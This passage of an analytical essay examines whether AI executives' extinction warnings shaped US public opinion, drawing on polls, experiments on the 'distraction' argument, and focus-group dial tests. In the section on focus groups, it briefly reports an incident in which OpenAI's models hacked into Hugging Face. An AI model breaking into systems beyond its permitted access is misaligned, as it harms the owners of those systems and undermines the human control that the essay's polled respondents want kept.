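People can also fear AI without believing the people who warn about it. In the Politico poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk, but only about half thought the warnings were sincere. At least an eighth of respondents therefore saw a risk but did not call the warnings sincere.

### Whether the warnings caused the fear

If AI leaders had turned the public against AI, opinion should have worsened most after they spoke out. Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44 percent expected more harm. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults in March, found that the figure had risen to 55 percent. In late September, after three weeks of headlines about extinction, it was 53 percent.

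Most of the change therefore came before the loudest warnings. In March, only 26 percent of voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI positively, Axios reported, which already made it less popular than the immigration enforcement agency ICE. The September warnings also made little difference in Reuters/Ipsos polling. The share of people who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent, a change small enough that it could be chance in a sample of that size.

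AI executives may have contributed to the rise in the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities, from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. Amodei was forecasting large job losses during that time. But people could also see how employers were using AI, and by March about half of them had used it themselves to look things up.

Public opinion of AI can improve while the warnings continue. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, even though Musk and Amodei kept warning of catastrophe. It rose to 39 percent in 2026.

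These questions were about AI in general, so the September warnings may have increased fear of extinction without changing what people expected in their daily lives. To measure that, a pollster would need answers to the same question about extinction from shortly before and shortly after 8 September.

The fear also doesn't seem to spread mainly among people who know nothing about AI. In Quinnipiac's March survey, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything, although people are poor judges of their own knowledge.

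Trump's dismissal of the danger also failed to persuade most of his own voters. He called it a hoax on 14 September, while Politico's poll was under way, yet 60 percent of those who had voted for him in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, as did 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a later poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 67 percent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

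### Testing the distraction argument

Calo, Bender and Kayser-Bril argue that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI does now. Torben Swoboda and colleagues (2025) reconstructed this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They thought sceptics about existential risk had mostly made their case in the popular media and that academics had seldom examined it rigorously.

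The distraction argument starts from the fact that attention is limited, but it also assumes that talk of extinction takes attention from present harm rather than from other topics, such as sport or new gadgets. It further assumes that the loss of attention changes what people do about the harm.

Finally, the distraction argument assumes that present harm deserves attention more than extinction does, which depends on how likely extinction is. A 10 percent chance would justify moving some attention to extinction. If the chance is practically zero, any attention is wasted, but a critic who believes that can simply argue that the danger is imaginary. The distraction argument therefore can't replace an argument about how dangerous AI is.

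Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people worry less about present harm. For *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), they ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis after seeing the results.

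Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some read headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read headlines about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared the groups' concerns.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harm. Participants were much more worried about present harm than about extinction. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, since a large drop in concern about present harm should have shown up among so many people.

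The experiments have two important limits. Participants read some headlines in a single sitting, which is much less exposure than a month of news about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi also measured concern, which is not scarce in the way that time and money are. A reader can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but a newspaper's only AI reporter cannot interview Coxon and cover a hearing about biased hiring software at the same time.

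Polls taken after the September warnings are consistent with the experiments. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a mid-September poll of 2,051 adults, found the two worries ranked in the same order. Neither result reflects concern about present harm alone, because harm by people using AI could include fraud that already happens and bioterrorism in the future.

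In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was lost jobs, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks running on his motorway day and night.

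Concern about AI's effect on the environment does not seem to have faded either. Common Dreams cites an Associated Press poll, published during the September alarm, in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about it, up from about half in 2025. The new data centres probably explain much of the increase, but if talk of extinction drew attention away from the environment, the effect was too small to prevent that increase.

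### Lawmakers, funders and editors

Critics can reply that they worried mainly about the people who make laws and spending decisions, not the general public. Calo worried about where governments and companies would spend their money, and Kayser-Bril about the politicians who negotiated the European AI Act. Hoes and Gilardi did not test lawmakers, funders or editors, who must choose between problems in a way that survey respondents do not. A legislature can pass only so many laws in a session, and a foundation that pays for research on rogue AI cannot spend the same money on a study of biased lending.

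Some politicians do follow the companies' lead. In her annual speech to the European Parliament in September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen supported slower AI development, saying that if the people building the technology were clear about this, Europe should be too. She also invited the leading laboratories to discuss how the European Union could support their efforts to control the pace, as Dima reports. Kayser-Bril had accused her of repeating the industry's words in 2023, and could reasonably say she had done it again.

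But Dima also writes that the European Union had spent most of the past year trying to build more computing capacity and get more people to use AI. Officials who want to catch up with the United States and China have a strong reason to neglect the harm AI does now, even if nobody warns of extinction. If European politicians have been distracted, it may be more because of AI's economic promise than because they fear it.

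Allaham and colleagues found far more coverage of AI's harm to society than of existential risk, so the evidence about editors does not favour the distraction argument.

The argument is hardest to assess when applied to lawmakers and funders. Researchers could count how many hearings, amendments and grants dealt with discrimination, privacy or working conditions before and after the two statements of 2023. A fall would be better evidence than a quotation from von der Leyen or a survey of the public, but it would not be conclusive, because elections and changes of staff also affect these numbers.

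### Which warnings persuade people

Naming famous executives may not be the best way to convince people that AI is dangerous. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups the research company ran in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants show how they feel about each part of a message by turning a dial as they listen.

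In the first round, the message was that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who ran AI companies themselves, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Between the rounds, the full story of OpenAI's models hacking into Hugging Face came out. Engagious removed the three names and told that story instead. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The story reminded participants of films like *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

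This result fits Jain's explanation for why voters gave AI such a low priority. A danger that had seemed theoretical became easier to believe once participants heard that something like it had happened. The result also suggests that OpenAI's accident persuaded participants more than its chief executive did.

Focus groups are small, however, and Engagious also changed other parts of the message in the second round. It acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. The participants may also have been different. The Hugging Face story may well have made the difference, but to test that, an experiment would have to change only that part of the message and give the two versions to similar people.

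The order of topics also seemed to matter. The most successful message began with present problems, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children, then told the Hugging Face story, and ended with catastrophe and laws that might prevent it. If this works more widely, people who warn of extinction need to talk about present harm to get others to listen, which is the opposite of what the distraction argument implies.

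Participants in the first round also supported six specific policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, mandatory reports of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Campaigners for such laws may therefore not need to make people fear extinction.

Engagious also tried an optimistic message on the groups, and it was no more persuasive. Participants doubted many of its claims about longer lives, plentiful food and a richer economy. They did not accept that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use or that it was an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. People's suspicion of AI companies evidently extends to the companies' promises, so an executive who stopped warning of catastrophe might not be received any better.

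### Suspicion and false alarms

Listeners usually find speakers more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams demonstrated this in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), using statements attributed to a convicted criminal. He was very persuasive when he argued for stricter courts, but unpersuasive when he argued for more lenient ones, which would have helped him.

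An executive who says that his own product may kill people appears to be arguing against his interests, so listeners should find him unusually believable. The manufactured-fear claim removes this advantage by suggesting that he gains from the warning. A listener who finds it plausible that fear sells AI needs no proof to hear the warning as self-serving, like the criminal's plea for leniency. This may be one reason the conservatives in the first round were unmoved by Musk, Altman and Amodei, though Engagious does not say whether they suspected the men's motives or simply found the danger hard to imagine.

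Repeated warnings can also lose their force if nothing happens. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found signs of this in American tornado records from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher, presumably because fewer people took shelter.

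Polls do not yet show Americans becoming bored with warnings about AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Fifty-five percent thought slowing down would be good, and 13 percent thought it would be bad.

Everyone knows by the next morning whether a predicted tornado came, but most warnings about AI, such as that it might someday cause extinction, have no date by which they could be proved wrong. Warnings with dates, such as Coxon's and Amodei's, are easier to discredit. If those dates pass without the predicted events, people who already distrust AI leaders will have a better reason to ignore the next warning, even if it is right.
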